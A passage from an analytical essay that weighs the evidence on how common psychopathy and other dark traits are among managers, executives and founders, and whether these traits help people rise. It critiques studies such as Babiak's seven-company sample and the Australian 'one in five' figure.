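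A more serious problem is that the link between trait and success may be different at the very top. Nearly all the data come from ordinary workers, students and managers, and the model extends the pattern found among them to one person in a million. The model also assumes that trait and success become independent at their extremes. *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* describes a condition for this kind of independence, introduced by Sibuya in 1960, which two bell-curve scores meet unless they are perfectly correlated. As the cutoff rises, someone above it on success becomes less likely to be above the same cutoff on the trait. With r at .30, only about three in ten thousand of the one-in-a-million leaders would also be one in a million on the trait. If only the most ruthless can win a struggle for power, the model will badly underestimate how many of them reach the top.

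The correlation can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose that people with some trait take bigger gambles, so that their average success is the same as everyone else's but their results are 20 per cent more spread out. The correlation between the trait and success would be zero, yet these people would be 2.6 times as likely as others to reach a level that one ordinary person in a hundred reaches, and about 37 times as likely to reach a level that one in a million reaches. Many more of them would also fail badly, but researchers don't survey failed candidates for president. Meldgin and colleagues likewise found in simulations of promotion that differences in spread between men and women could often matter more than differences in average ratings. This seems worth studying in research on psychopathy, because bold and impulsive people plausibly take bigger gambles.

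Unreliable questionnaires make correlations look weaker than they are. For the most widely used narcissism inventory, Grijalva and colleagues report a correlation of .13 with becoming a leader, which rises to .16 after a correction for measurement error. But part of that correction is for error in measuring who became a leader, and some of this apparent error may be real luck in who gets chosen, which the correction should not remove. Using .13 instead of .16 in the model lowers the share of extreme scorers among one-in-a-million leaders from 6.0 to 4.5 per cent.

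Studies confined to leaders are misleading in a different way, because they understate the link between a trait and success. If the correlation is .30 in the population, it will be only about .10 among the most successful 1 per cent, who differ little in how successful they are. Callousness may therefore have helped people become chief executives even if a study of chief executives finds almost no link between callousness and success.

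The model already includes luck as part of the success score, and the more luck matters, the lower r will be. Swedish records give some idea of how much it matters. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2014), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, looked at the cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height of chief executives at age 18. Those who went on to run large companies were in the top 5 per cent of the population on these traits, but in the top 0.2 per cent in pay. If pay stands in for success, that implies a correlation between .5 and .6, which is far higher than any found for dark traits. Even so, another version of the paper reports that more than a hundred other managers and executives scored higher on these traits than the median large-company chief executive.

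*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used similar data on competence for the whole Swedish population to study the country's municipal politicians and national legislators. Comparable records of dark traits would let researchers measure r directly, instead of relying on estimates from small groups of students and employees.

Finally, some rulers never compete for office. A crown prince who succeeds his father needs no particular success score, so apart from any traits that run in the family, he is as likely as anyone else to have an extreme score. If half of a group of rulers had inherited their positions and the other half had won one-in-a-million contests with r at .16, about 3.5 per cent of the group would have extreme scores.

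## How common psychopathy is among corporate managers and executives

In 2002 Robert Hare told a meeting of Canadian police officers that some psychopaths are in the boardroom rather than in prison. He was answering an audience member who turned out to be a journalist, and within days newspapers around the world had repeated the remark. Hare had very little evidence for it at the time, and most of the evidence since then comes from one study that he and two colleagues published in 2010. Press reports have put the share of psychopaths among business leaders at between 4 and 21 per cent, but these figures come from a few small samples that researchers scored in very different ways.

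### The study of seven American companies

*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) reports PCL-R scores for 203 people whose employers had chosen them for management development programmes. They worked at seven US companies, which ranged in size from 150 to more than 40,000 employees. Twenty-one were chief executives, presidents or division presidents. Another 51 were vice-presidents, 41 were directors, 42 were managers or supervisors, three held other management posts, and 45 did not manage anyone. More than three quarters were men, and the average age was 46.

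Paul Babiak, a consultant to all seven companies, did the scoring. He had interviewed everyone in the sample, watched them at work, and talked to their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. He had also read personnel files that included job applications, references and background checks. He left out two of the 20 items, on parole and criminal versatility, because they did not apply to these people, and scaled up the total from the other 18. Babiak and the companies had agreed that he would not tell anyone there exactly what he was studying, so the managers presumably had no reason to be on their guard.

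The managers and executives in the sample scored an average of 3.6 out of 40 for psychopathy, compared with about 22 for male offenders, and four in five scored 3 or less. But nine people (4.4 per cent) scored 25 or more, and eight of them (3.9 per cent) reached 30, the usual cut-off for psychopathy. The highest score was 34.

Babiak and colleagues compared the managers with 514 American adults from an earlier community study. They first multiplied each manager's score by 24/40 to get a rough equivalent on the screening version of the checklist. The managers' average was slightly lower than the community's, at 2.2 against 2.7, but more of them had high scores: 5.9 per cent reached 13, the cut-off for possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2 per cent of the community sample. At the full cut-off of 18, the figures were 3 per cent and 0.2 per cent. (A score of 30 converts to 18, so the 3 per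 cent should presumably be 3.9.)

These ratios are less reliable than they look. In a sample of 514, 0.2 per cent is one person, so the claim that psychopathy is fifteen times as common among managers depends on one member of the comparison group. The comparison at 13 points is more reliable, but it still involves only about twelve managers and six members of the public.

The managers' group also had a higher share of men, at 78 per cent against 38 per cent in the community sample. Sanz-García and colleagues' meta-analysis found that 7.9 per cent of men and 2.9 per cent of women met the various definitions of psychopathy. If the same ratio applies here, a community sample with the same share of men as the managers' group would have had a rate of about 1.7 per cent at the lower cut-off. The managers' rate would still be about three and a half times as high.

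### What colleagues thought of the high scorers

The companies had collected colleagues' ratings of 140 of the 203 people. Five to ten colleagues, usually chosen by the participant, rated each one anonymously. People with higher psychopathy scores tended to get better ratings for communication skills (r = .33), strategic thinking (r = .30) and creativity (r = .27), but worse ratings for being a team player (r = −.71) and management style (r = −.49). They also tended to get worse formal performance appraisals (r = −.41), which usually came from their immediate boss.

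A typical high scorer might be a director who presents very well but whose own team avoids him. The companies invited such people to join the programmes despite having their bad reviews on file. While Babiak was collecting his data, the companies dismissed two people in the sample for poor performance, and neither had a high psychopathy score. Two high scorers were on probation, one for a conflict with his boss and the other for poor technical work, and both took legal action against their employers.

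The correlation between psychopathy and poor teamwork is probably overstated, because Babiak scored people after talking to many of the colleagues who rated their teamwork. If a subordinate told him that her boss took credit for her work, he may have given the boss a higher score for manipulation, and she may also have rated the boss as a poor team player. This would not explain the good ratings for communication and strategy, since people who resent a colleague don't usually rate him highly.

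### How far to trust the 4 per cent

Only eight people scored above the cut-off, so sampling error alone makes the 3.9 per cent estimate imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 8 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the result depends on Babiak's judgement. He discussed some cases with Hare and another psychologist trained in the PCL-R, but no second rater scored the managers independently. He and Hare had also published a popular book about psychopaths at work, *Snakes in Suits*, in 2006. If Babiak scored four of the eight high scorers too harshly, the true figure for the sample is 2 per cent.

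The scores give some reason to suspect that the rater decided early on that certain people were psychopaths and then marked them up on every item. If psychopathy is a matter of degree, more people should score in the high twenties than in the thirties, yet only one person scored between 25 and 29, while eight scored 30 or more. The individual items also correlated very strongly with one another, at .59 on average. However, a handful of people who really had nearly all the features would produce similar scores, and without a second rater it is hard to tell which happened.

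The choice of companies and people may also have raised or lowered the rate. Babiak's work for the companies included helping teams whose morale was falling, and the companies knew that he was interested in problem employees. Firms with a difficult executive may be more likely to hire such a consultant. If charming manipulators are also more likely than other managers to be picked for development programmes, the rate among managers in general would be lower than in the sample. But the companies with the worst problems may refuse to admit researchers, which would make the sample's rate too low.

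### "One in 25 chief executives"

People soon began citing the 4 per cent figure as a claim about business leaders, and some wrote "CEOs" instead. In *Is one in 25 business leaders a psychopath?*, Hayward attributes the claim to an appearance by Babiak and Hare on the BBC programme *Horizon*.

The study does not support either wording. More than a fifth of the sample did not manage anyone, and only about a tenth were chief executives or presidents. Babiak and colleagues give the ranks of seven of the nine people who scored 25 or more, none of whom was a chief executive or president: two were vice-presidents, two were directors, two were managers or supervisors, and one was in another management post. Fradera (2013), in *Workplace psychopathy*, writes that the high scorers tended to hold higher positions, but the correlation between psychopathy and rank was .02. The high scorers were also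 no more likely than anyone else to be on their company's list of people with high potential.

A sample of 21 chief executives is too small to show that psychopathy is rare among them. Even if none of the 21 reached the cut-off, the true rate could be as high as 16 per cent.

### "One in five"

The most alarming figure comes from research that the psychologist Nathan Brooks presented at a conference in Melbourne in September 2016. The organisers' press release, the Australian Psychological Society's *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*, reported that 21 per cent of 261 professionals in supply-chain management had clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits, a share it called comparable to that in prisons. News outlets soon ran headlines saying that one in five chief executives was a psychopath.

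The 261 people were purchasing and supply professionals who belonged to an Australian organisation. They might negotiate with suppliers or manage warehouses, but few are likely to run a company. The New Daily's *The office psychopath is more common than we thought* (2016) quotes Brooks as saying that his team had looked at about 1,000 people and that the supply-chain study was "the most interesting". Across the team's research, the share with psychopathic traits ranged from 3 to 21 per cent, so the famous 21 per cent was the highest figure. The press release also promoted a tool the team had developed for screening job applicants.

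The researchers used the PPI-R and counted everyone with a T-score of 65 or more. About 6.7 per cent of the reference group would be expected to score that high. The rate among the supply professionals was about three times that, and with 261 people the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

However, the same questionnaire and cut-off gave a similarly high rate among ordinary people. For his doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Manifestation of Psychopathic Personality Characteristics Across Populations*, Brooks (2017) gave the PPI-R to a community sample, a business sample of working professionals and MBA students, and a group of offenders on probation or parole. In *Criminal and Noncriminal Psychopathy*, Brooks, Fritzon and colleagues (2020) later published the share of each group that scored 65 or more. The margins of error in the table are calculated from each group's size.

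| Group | People | Share with T of 65 or more | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply professionals | 261 | 21% | 17–26% |
| Community sample | 115 | 18.3% | 12–26% |
| Business sample | 60 | 11.7% | 6–22% |
| Offenders | 44 | 9.1% | 4–21% |

These figures are probably not accurate rates of psychopathy, because they would make psychopaths twice as common among the general public as among convicted offenders. The published norms may not have fitted the people tested, or a high total on the PPI-R may often reflect something other than psychopathy. For example, boldness adds to the total, and the business sample scored higher on boldness than the other two groups in the thesis. The supply professionals' 21 per cent is not reliably different from the community sample's 18.3 per cent.

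The comparison with prisons also relies on two different instruments. Estimates that 15 to 25 per cent of prisoners are psychopaths come from trained raters who used the PCL-R with a cut-off of 30. Nobody knows how many of the 261 supply professionals would have reached 30, but the number would be small if the PCL-R identifies far fewer psychopaths in business than the PPI-R does, as it does in the general public.

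### A retraction that concerned something else

A few days after the conference, Brooks and his supervisor, Katarina Fritzon, published a review of earlier research in the journal *Crime Psychology Review*, suggesting that as many as one in five corporate executives showed the hallmarks of a psychopath. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, reports that Fritzon received a complaint the next month, after a doctoral student at another university found sentences in the review that resembled a passage in her own thesis. Fritzon, who had examined the thesis, said she had paraphrased the passage by mistake, thinking it came from Brooks's draft. The journal retracted the review in June 2017.

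The complaint was about copied text in a discussion of theory, and the one-in-five finding itself was not withdrawn. The journal's notice gives no detailed reason, and Fritzon's account does not mention the data on the 261 professionals. Those data are in a separate book chapter by Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues, *Problem personalities in the workplace*, which mainly describes how the team developed its screening questionnaire. Brooks's thesis does not contain them either, since it uses the three other samples in the table. The reasons to doubt the 21 per cent figure are the instrument, the cut-off and the kind of people in the sample.

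### The pooled figure for organisations

Sanz-García and colleagues combined the available studies of people at work and estimated a psychopathy rate of 12.9 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent in community samples. The workplace figure comes from only three samples, with a total of 668 people. Two are Babiak's managers and the Australian supply professionals. The third is from *Relationship between the extent of psychopathic features among corporate managers* (2016), in which Spencer and Byrne gave the Levenson questionnaire to 204 people at an Australian advertising agency and counted those with a T-score above 70.

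The pooled rate implies that the agency's own rate was about 14 per cent. The three studies therefore found rates of roughly 4, 14 and 21 per cent, and only the study with the lowest rate used a trained rater. The supply professionals are the largest group and have the highest rate, so excluding them would lower the average to between 8 and 9 per cent. The published 95 per cent interval is already wide, running from 3.2 to 24.7 per cent.

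The pooled figure is also weak evidence about leaders. Nearly half of the people at the advertising agency were low-level employees, and only about twenty were senior managers. Sanz-García and colleagues describe the group as workers in organisations and advise caution because there are few studies.

The 1.2 per cent rate that Sanz-García and colleagues give for the general population with the PCL-R includes Babiak's 203 managers. Dividing 3.9 by 1.2 therefore compares the managers with a group that contains them, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. The team's later figure of 0.27 per cent uses only community studies, and compared with that rate, psychopathy was about fourteen times as common among the managers. This ratio is no more dependable than the others, because the 0.27 per cent also represents only a few people.

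### Other surveys of people in business

A smaller study of finance workers in New York is consistent with the other findings. According to Brooks and colleagues, Howe and colleagues (2014) gave the PPI-R to 55 people and found that 7.3 per cent, or only four people, scored at least two standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent would be expected to score that high.

Two large online surveys compared average psychopathy scores across occupations. Sanz-García and colleagues describe one by the psychologist Kevin Dutton, in which 5,400 people completed the Levenson questionnaire and gave their profession. In Britain, chief executives had the highest scores, followed by lawyers and people working in radio and television. Priests, chefs and civil servants were also in the top ten. In the other survey, Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues (2014) had usable answers from 3,388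 people, and those in management positions scored higher than the others. Participants volunteered, and nobody checked their job titles. Some who called themselves chief executives may run one-person companies, and exaggerating one's status is itself a sign of psychopathy.

Researchers disagree about whether psychopathy is more common at higher ranks. Babiak and colleagues found no relationship, and neither did Howe's study of finance workers. Spencer and Byrne found higher scores on primary psychopathy, the callous and manipulative part, among the agency's senior managers, though there were few of them. *Personality Pathology and the Dark Side of Buyer–Supplier Relationships* (Croom, Fritzon and Brooks, 2021) also reports a significant relationship with seniority, and a higher rate of psychopathic traits than earlier corporate studies had found. Simon Croom published a commentary in *Fortune*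 the same year, headlined *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths*. Three of these four studies relied on self-report questionnaires. In Howe's study, boldness was the only part of psychopathy that varied with income, so it matters which part a researcher correlates with rank.

### Senior managers, bad bosses and fraud cases

In 2005, Belinda Board and Katarina Fritzon compared 39 senior managers with psychiatric patients and offenders. The managers had elevated histrionic (theatrical and attention-seeking), narcissistic and obsessive-compulsive traits. A manager with all three might be vain, perfectionist and hard to work for without being a psychopath. Fradera, summarising a review by Sarah Francis Smith and Scott Lilienfeld, objects that the scales used in research of this kind measured other traits, such as narcissism, and were not well validated. Board and Fritzon's study therefore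 gives no rate of psychopathy.

Clive Boddy has studied the question by asking employees to rate their managers on a short psychopathy scale. In his 2011 survey of 304 people in Britain, those who described their managers as psychopathic reported more conflict and bullying and felt worse at work. These surveys are useful for studying what it is like to work for such a manager, but they are a poor way to count psychopaths. Untrained employees may rate any bully as a psychopath, and several may be describing the same manager. Asking about a whole career would inflate the number further. If 4 per cent of managers were psychopaths and everyone had ten managers over a lifetime, about a third of employees would have worked for one.

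Günter Stahl, Milda Zilinskaite and Stephan Döring applied the PCL-R to six chief executives who had presided over enormous frauds, including those at Enron and WorldCom. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* (2022) reports that all six scored above the population average but below the cut-off for psychopathy. The researchers saw Machiavellian tendencies in all of them and strong narcissistic traits in two. They found no sign of similar behaviour in childhood or adolescence, and they blamed the companies' weak controls and badly designed incentives as well as the men.

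This is good evidence that a chief executive can be at the centre of a huge fraud without meeting the usual definition of a psychopath, but weak evidence about how many do meet it. If a quarter of such executives scored above the cut-off, a group of six would still include none about 18 per cent of the time. The PCL-R also counts early misconduct, which makes it hard for someone who first broke the law at fifty, in an office job, to reach the cut-off of 30.

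### The range that the evidence allows

The true rate of psychopathy among managers and professionals at American companies, using a PCL-R cut-off of 30, is probably between 1 and 8 per cent. The upper end allows for sampling error in Babiak's study. The lower end allows for the possibility that he scored people too high and that the companies had unusually many difficult people. The lower half of the range seems more likely, since Babiak's interest in the subject would more easily lead him to overcount psychopaths than to undercount them. Even 1 per cent would be several times the rate in community studies that used the full cut-off, so psychopathy is probably more common among managers than in the public, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

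Questionnaires put the rate of psychopathy in business samples at 7 to 21 per cent. These figures do little to narrow the range of plausible rates, because the cut-offs vary and one community sample had a rate of 18 per cent. No instrument has produced a usable estimate for chief executives of large companies.

A better study would draw managers at random from the staff lists of many companies, along with non-managers of the same age and sex. Two trained raters would score each person independently, without seeing the company's performance reviews. To distinguish a rate of 4 per cent from one of 1 per cent with reasonable confidence, the researchers would need about 420 people in each group. To estimate a rate near 4 per cent to within one percentage point, they would need around 1,500 managers. Chief executives would need a separate sample, because even 1,500 randomly chosen managers would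 include very few of them. Researchers could save money by giving everyone a questionnaire first, then interviewing all the high scorers and a random selection of the rest. They would still have to persuade companies to take part. The companies that Babiak studied let him in only after he had earned their trust as a consultant.

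## Whether dark traits help people rise in organisations

To reach a senior post, a person usually has to apply for it, impress the people choosing, and keep a good enough reputation to be promoted again. A dark trait could help at one of these steps and hurt at another. Most of the research is about making an impression, because psychologists can put strangers in a room and see within an hour who takes charge, while studying promotion takes years.

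### Applying

People who badly want power are more likely to look for openings and put themselves forward. *Dark Personalities in the Workplace* (Schyns, Braun and Wisse, 2019) cites several researchers who argue that power, wealth and admiration appeal especially to people high on the dark triad.

Feeling unsure of themselves may make people with dark traits keener to lead. *Leadership and the dark triad of personality* describes three experiments, with 141, 238 and 602 participants, in which people high on the dark triad reacted to uncertainty about themselves with more hostility towards others, and this hostility made them keener to lead. If the same happens in companies, a reorganisation that leaves everyone unsure of their place might prompt more people with dark traits to seek leadership roles.

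However, being keen to lead in an experiment differs somewhat from applying for a job. Better evidence is scarce because most studies of dark traits at work are surveys in which people describe themselves once, according to *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of research on the dark triad in organisations.

### Being picked

Job interviews give people a reason to praise themselves, which narcissists do readily. Schyns and colleagues cite research that links narcissism to success in interviews, at least in Western countries. They also cite studies in which Machiavellian people were more willing to be dishonest with an interviewer.

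Many companies also watch candidates do group exercises. In a leaderless group discussion, several people work on a problem with nobody in charge, and observers rate who acts like a leader. In a 2008 study by Brunell and colleagues, narcissistic managers tended to be rated as leaders in such a discussion, even though the raters were independent experts with at least 20 hours of training.

Psychologists distinguish leadership emergence, which is becoming a leader or being seen as one, from leadership effectiveness, which is how well a person leads. *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* explains that emergence has more to do with getting ahead of others, so outgoing and assertive people should be more likely to emerge as leaders whether or not they lead well.

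The best figures on narcissism come from *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015), which combined 18 samples with a total of 3,131 people. It found a correlation of .12 between narcissism and emergence as a leader, or .16 after correcting for measurement error. The corrected correlation was .17 in the 12 undergraduate samples and .12 among working adults.

Extraversion seems to account for all of narcissists' advantage in emerging as leaders. Narcissism correlates at .55 with extraversion, and an earlier meta-analysis found that extraversion correlates at .33 with leadership emergence. If narcissists' only advantage were being more extraverted, the expected correlation between narcissism and emergence would be .55 × .33, or .18, slightly more than the .16 that Grijalva and colleagues found. When they held extraversion constant, the effect of narcissism fell to −.03,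 which is indistinguishable from zero.

Narcissists tend to be outgoing, so a group that picks its most outgoing member will pick narcissists more often than chance would. But it will not favour a narcissist over an equally outgoing person who is modest and considerate, so the entitled and exploitative side of narcissism seems to bring no advantage of its own.

The main source on psychopathy is *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), the meta-analysis of 92 samples mentioned earlier. It found that psychopathy had a weak positive correlation with leadership emergence and a weak negative one with effectiveness, and that both relationships were slightly curved. The selection model described earlier assumed a correlation of .07 with emergence, which is consistent with a weak relationship. The paper concludes that concern about psychopathic leaders in organisations may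 be overblown.

The overall result combines different patterns for men and women. Psychopathic men were slightly more likely than other men to emerge as leaders, and others rated them slightly more effective. Psychopathic women were about as likely as other women to emerge as leaders, but others rated them less effective. Iowa State University (2018), where Credé works, headed this part of its press release "Men get away with it". In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Landay and Harms likewise attribute the difference to a double standard.

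A double standard is one plausible reason. Another possible reason is that psychopathy is less common among women, so a woman with a given score differs more from other women than a man with the same score does from other men. Either way, because most senior executives are men, a correlation averaged over both sexes probably understates how much psychopathy helps people competing for the top jobs.

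Machiavellianism has the most data but the least clear results. *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (Dolan, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Alexander Marbut, Harms and Credé of 163 samples and 510,925 people. The findings on whether Machiavellians attain leadership were inconsistent, and Marbut summarises them as showing that Machiavellians are no less likely than anyone else to be placed in leadership roles. A moderate level may work best. In a small experimental literature that Schyns and colleagues review, a 1978 study found that groups chose people with medium Machiavellianism more often than people with low or high scores.

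### Being promoted

Narcissists make their best impression on strangers. In 1998 Delroy Paulhus had groups meet for discussions over several weeks. After the first meeting, members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining, but by the end they called them hostile, arrogant and cold. Grijalva and colleagues found the same tendency across studies, with a correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader of .18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and .09 when they had known them longer. However, the second figure comes from only five samples, and the margins of error overlap. In a 2016 study that Schyns and colleagues describe, the correlation eventually turned negative.

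Promotion usually depends on people who have known the candidate for much longer than a week, so narcissism should help less at this stage. It doesn't seem to hurt much either. Across 32 samples with 5,593 people, Grijalva and colleagues found a correlation of only .03 between narcissism and leaders' effectiveness as rated by others. When leaders rated their own effectiveness, the correlation was .29. A company that gives weight to self-appraisals in promotion decisions will therefore tend to favour narcissists, even though their bosses consider them hardly more effective than other leaders.

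Psychopathy and Machiavellianism are more of a handicap, since O'Boyle and colleagues linked both to poorer job performance across 245 samples and 43,907 people. Landay and colleagues found that psychopathic leaders did worst on transformational leadership, which means inspiring people and helping them develop. Psychopathy had a moderate negative correlation with this style and only a weak negative one with general effectiveness. This suggests that psychopathic leaders are much harder on the people below them than their performance ratings indicate.

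The gap appears to be wider still for Machiavellians. In the meta-analysis that Dolan describes, leaders' Machiavellianism explained nearly half of the variation in how followers rated their relationship with the leader, and more than a quarter of the variation in abusive supervision. Yet bosses and co-workers were no less likely to see Machiavellians as effective. Both figures may be inflated, since some followers may have rated both the leader's character and behaviour. But Marbut also says peers and supervisors tend not to notice how bad the worst cases are, and recommends asking subordinates, with anonymity guaranteed.

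How much a dark trait harms someone's chances of promotion therefore depends on whom the company asks. Suppose two managers compete for a directorship. One bullies his team and reports good quarterly figures, while the other treats her team well and reports slightly worse ones. A board that hears only from their boss will probably promote the bully. Asking the team may not help if nobody acts on the answers, as happened in the companies Babiak studied.

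### Following people through their careers

Studies of sitting managers cannot show whether the managers' traits came before their promotion. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies that avoid this problem. The participants, 457 in the first study and 214 in the second, had completed a Big Five questionnaire for course credit as students at American universities. The researchers traced them at least ten years later, and an average of 14 years later.

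Anderson and colleagues studied disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, which overlaps heavily with the dark traits. They measured power by asking people how much influence they had over important decisions, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they stood in their organisation. In the second study, 540 co-workers also rated the participants' influence, and their ratings agreed well with the participants' own.

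Extraverted students had gained more power, with standardised effects of .25 and .24 in the two studies. Disagreeable students had gained no more or less power than others, with effects of .05 and .02. This held for men and women, in large and small organisations, and in organisations that employees described as harsh and selfish. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very disagreeable or very agreeable ones.

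The co-workers' ratings in the second study suggest why. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, and people who did so tended to have more power, but disagreeable people were also less generous and helpful, and people like that tended to have less. For each standard deviation of disagreeableness, the researchers estimated that this aggression raised power by .11 standard deviations and the lack of generosity lowered it by .16, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

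These results are compatible with the meta-analysis on psychopathy, though they may seem to contradict it. Pooling the two studies gives a correlation between disagreeableness and power of about .04, with a margin of error from roughly −.04 to .11. That is consistent with a true correlation of .07, but not with one of .28.

The studies offer limited evidence about people at the very top. The participants had attended selective universities and were on average about 38 at the end, too young for most of them to have become chief executives. About a third of the people the researchers reached for the first study took part. Very few of the participants can have been psychopaths. If 1.2 per cent were, the two studies together included about eight.

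By contrast, RealKM's *Are the “dark triad” personality traits really that bad?* quotes a 15-year study in which people with psychopathic and narcissistic characteristics moved towards the top of their organisations and did better financially. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different traits. Disagreeableness leaves out the outgoing, assertive side of narcissism, which seems to be the side that helps people rise.

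Results also depend on which traits a study controls for. In *Do bad guys get ahead or fall behind?*, Spurk, Keller and Hirschi (2016) analysed 793 early-career employees in German private industry. More narcissistic employees earned more, and more Machiavellian ones were more likely to hold a leadership position. More psychopathic employees earned less, were less likely to hold a leadership position and were less satisfied with their careers.

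Spurk and colleagues estimated the effect of each trait with the other two held constant. This removes much of what psychopathy shares with narcissism and Machiavellianism, such as self-promotion and calculated manipulation, and leaves more of its impulsiveness. Psychopathy could therefore have a negative estimated effect even if psychopathic people as a group did slightly better than average. The employees also already held their positions, so it is unclear whether their traits came first, since a few years of office politics might make anyone more cynical.

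### Managers and chief executives compared with other people

Few studies directly compare managers with non-managers. For psychopathy, the largest is an online survey by Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues, in which managers scored higher than non-managers. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* reports that most associations in the survey were small or at best medium, and the researchers measured each outcome with only a few questions.

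Grijalva and colleagues compared the spread of leaders' narcissism scores with the spread in the published test norms and found that the variance among leaders was .97 times as large. This result does not rule out selection for narcissism, because the selection model predicts almost the same number. With a correlation of .16, the variance among the most successful 1 per cent would be about .98 times the population's. The result does count against the idea that companies weed out extreme narcissists. In the earlier example, where extreme narcissists were half as common among leaders as in the population, the variance among leaders would be about half the population's.

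It is hard to say whether chief executives are more narcissistic than other people, because most of the research compares chief executives with one another. Schyns and colleagues report that the more narcissistic ones receive larger pay packages, that the gap between their pay and their team's is wider, and that their companies face more and longer lawsuits.

If one person in ten thousand becomes chief executive of a large company, and the correlation is between .12 (the figure for working adults) and .16, the selection model roughly implies that chief executives would on average be about half to two thirds of a standard deviation more narcissistic than the public. Between 3 and 4 per cent of them would be as narcissistic as the population's top 1 per cent. The estimate assumes that what helps people in group exercises also helps them rise to the top of an organisation, which nobody has shown.

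The estimate could also be too low, because narcissistic chief executives take bigger risks. Chatterjee and Hambrick found that chief executives who scored high on their narcissism index made more and larger acquisitions, and that their companies' results were more extreme and volatile. If narcissists take similar risks earlier in their careers, more of them will reach the very top than their average results would suggest.

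### Why the prevalence and the correlations disagree

Babiak and colleagues found that 5.9 per cent of their managers reached the cut-off for possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2 per cent of a community sample. If the managers were the most successful 1 per cent of people, the selection model would need a correlation of about .28 between psychopathy and success to produce that difference, four times the .07 assumed earlier. Psychopathy would have to help people about as much as conscientiousness or extraversion, which correlated with leadership at .28 and .31 in *Personality and leadership* (Judge, Bono and colleagues, 2002), a meta-analysis of 73 samples.

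The correlation needed changes with the assumptions:

| Managers' position | Rate in the public | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1.2% | .28 |
| Top 1% | 1.7%, adjusted for the share of men | .22 |
| Top 1%, reached in three independent rounds | 1.2% | .19 in each round |
| Top 10% | 1.2% | .49 |
| Top 10% | 1.7%, adjusted for the share of men | .37 |

Many people in Babiak's sample did not manage anyone, so the top 10 per cent is probably more accurate than the top 1 per cent. That would make the mismatch even larger.

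The study may overstate how common psychopathy is among managers. With a correlation of .07, about 1.9 per cent of the top 1 per cent would reach the cut-off. That would be four people in Babiak's sample, but he found about twelve. Chance alone would produce twelve or more in fewer than one in a thousand samples. But the community rate is uncertain too, because it rests on six people in a mostly female sample. If the true rate for a comparable group were 2.5 per cent, the model would predict about eight managers, and twelve or more would turn up in nearly one in ten samples. Babiak may have scored a few people slightly too high, which could account for the rest.

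The correlations could also be too low, because many studies of emergence observe students for only an hour or so, and a small advantage may build up over a career. The model suggests that this accumulation would not be enough by itself. If people reached the top 1 per cent through three independent rounds of selection, with a correlation of .07 in each, about 2.4 per cent of managers would be above the cut-off.

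The third possibility is that extreme psychopaths rise in some way that people with moderately high scores do not. Babiak's averages give this some support. A correlation of .28 would put the managers' average three quarters of a standard deviation above the public's, but it was slightly below the public's. No positive correlation in the model can raise the share of extreme scorers while lowering the average. The sample looks more like a group of unusually well-behaved people with a handful of psychopaths.

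Many companies may have a few successful psychopaths. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Office Jerks Get Ahead* describes research in which successful psychopaths were more assertive and conscientious than unsuccessful ones. If a few psychopaths have the self-control to build a career and the rest lose one job after another, the overall correlation between psychopathy and success could be close to zero even though those few did very well.

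However, the average may be low because the checklist includes items on crime and irresponsibility, on which people with long corporate careers will mostly score zero. The curves that Landay and colleagues found also cast some doubt on the idea that extreme psychopaths do especially well. In their summary for the SPSP, Landay and Harms suggest that moderate psychopathic tendencies may be best for leading effectively and that high levels are harmful.

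It seems most likely that Babiak's figure is too high and the measured correlation somewhat too low, especially for men. If the true correlation were .15, about 3 per cent of the top 1 per cent would reach the cut-off for possible psychopathy, two and a half times the share in the public. About 0.27 per cent of the public reach the full cut-off. In the model, about 0.5 per cent of the top 1 per cent reach it with a correlation of .07, and 0.8 per cent with .15. Both figures are just below the range of 1 to 8 per cent that is consistent with Babiak's data.

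Existing studies include too few extreme psychopaths to rule out that they are a special case. If 1.2 per cent of people are above the lower cut-off, researchers would need to begin with more than eight thousand people starting their first job to follow a hundred who are above it.

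## Entrepreneurs and founders of technology companies

A founder is in charge from the first day, without anyone having to appoint him. An employee who wants to run a company usually has to satisfy a series of bosses over many years, and some of them will have heard how he treats his staff. The people who later judge a founder are mostly investors, who look at his pitch and at how fast the company grows and may never talk to the people working under him. If the company does very well, he may also be able to keep special shares that prevent anyone from dismissing him.

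Dark traits could be more common among founders than among salaried executives, because complaints from colleagues are less likely to stop a founder. But founders also depend heavily on goodwill at the start. A company of four people loses a quarter of its workforce if one engineer feels exploited and leaves.

### Wanting to start a company

Much of the research relies on surveys of students about whether they intend to start a business. In *The Dark Triad and Nascent Entrepreneurship*, Hmieleski and Lerner (2016) surveyed 508 business undergraduates and 234 MBA students and found that the more narcissistic students had stronger intentions to become entrepreneurs.

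The two researchers then looked at the motives of the students who were keenest. They used the economist William Baumol's distinction between productive and unproductive entrepreneurship. A productive entrepreneur makes society richer, for instance by selling a better product. An unproductive one gets rich at other people's expense, perhaps by lobbying for a rule that keeps competitors out. According to *The Dark Triad and Nascent Entrepreneurship*, all three dark traits were associated with unproductive motives, while their relationship with productive motives varied by trait. Dark traits may therefore affect what kind of company people want to build as well as whether they want to build one.

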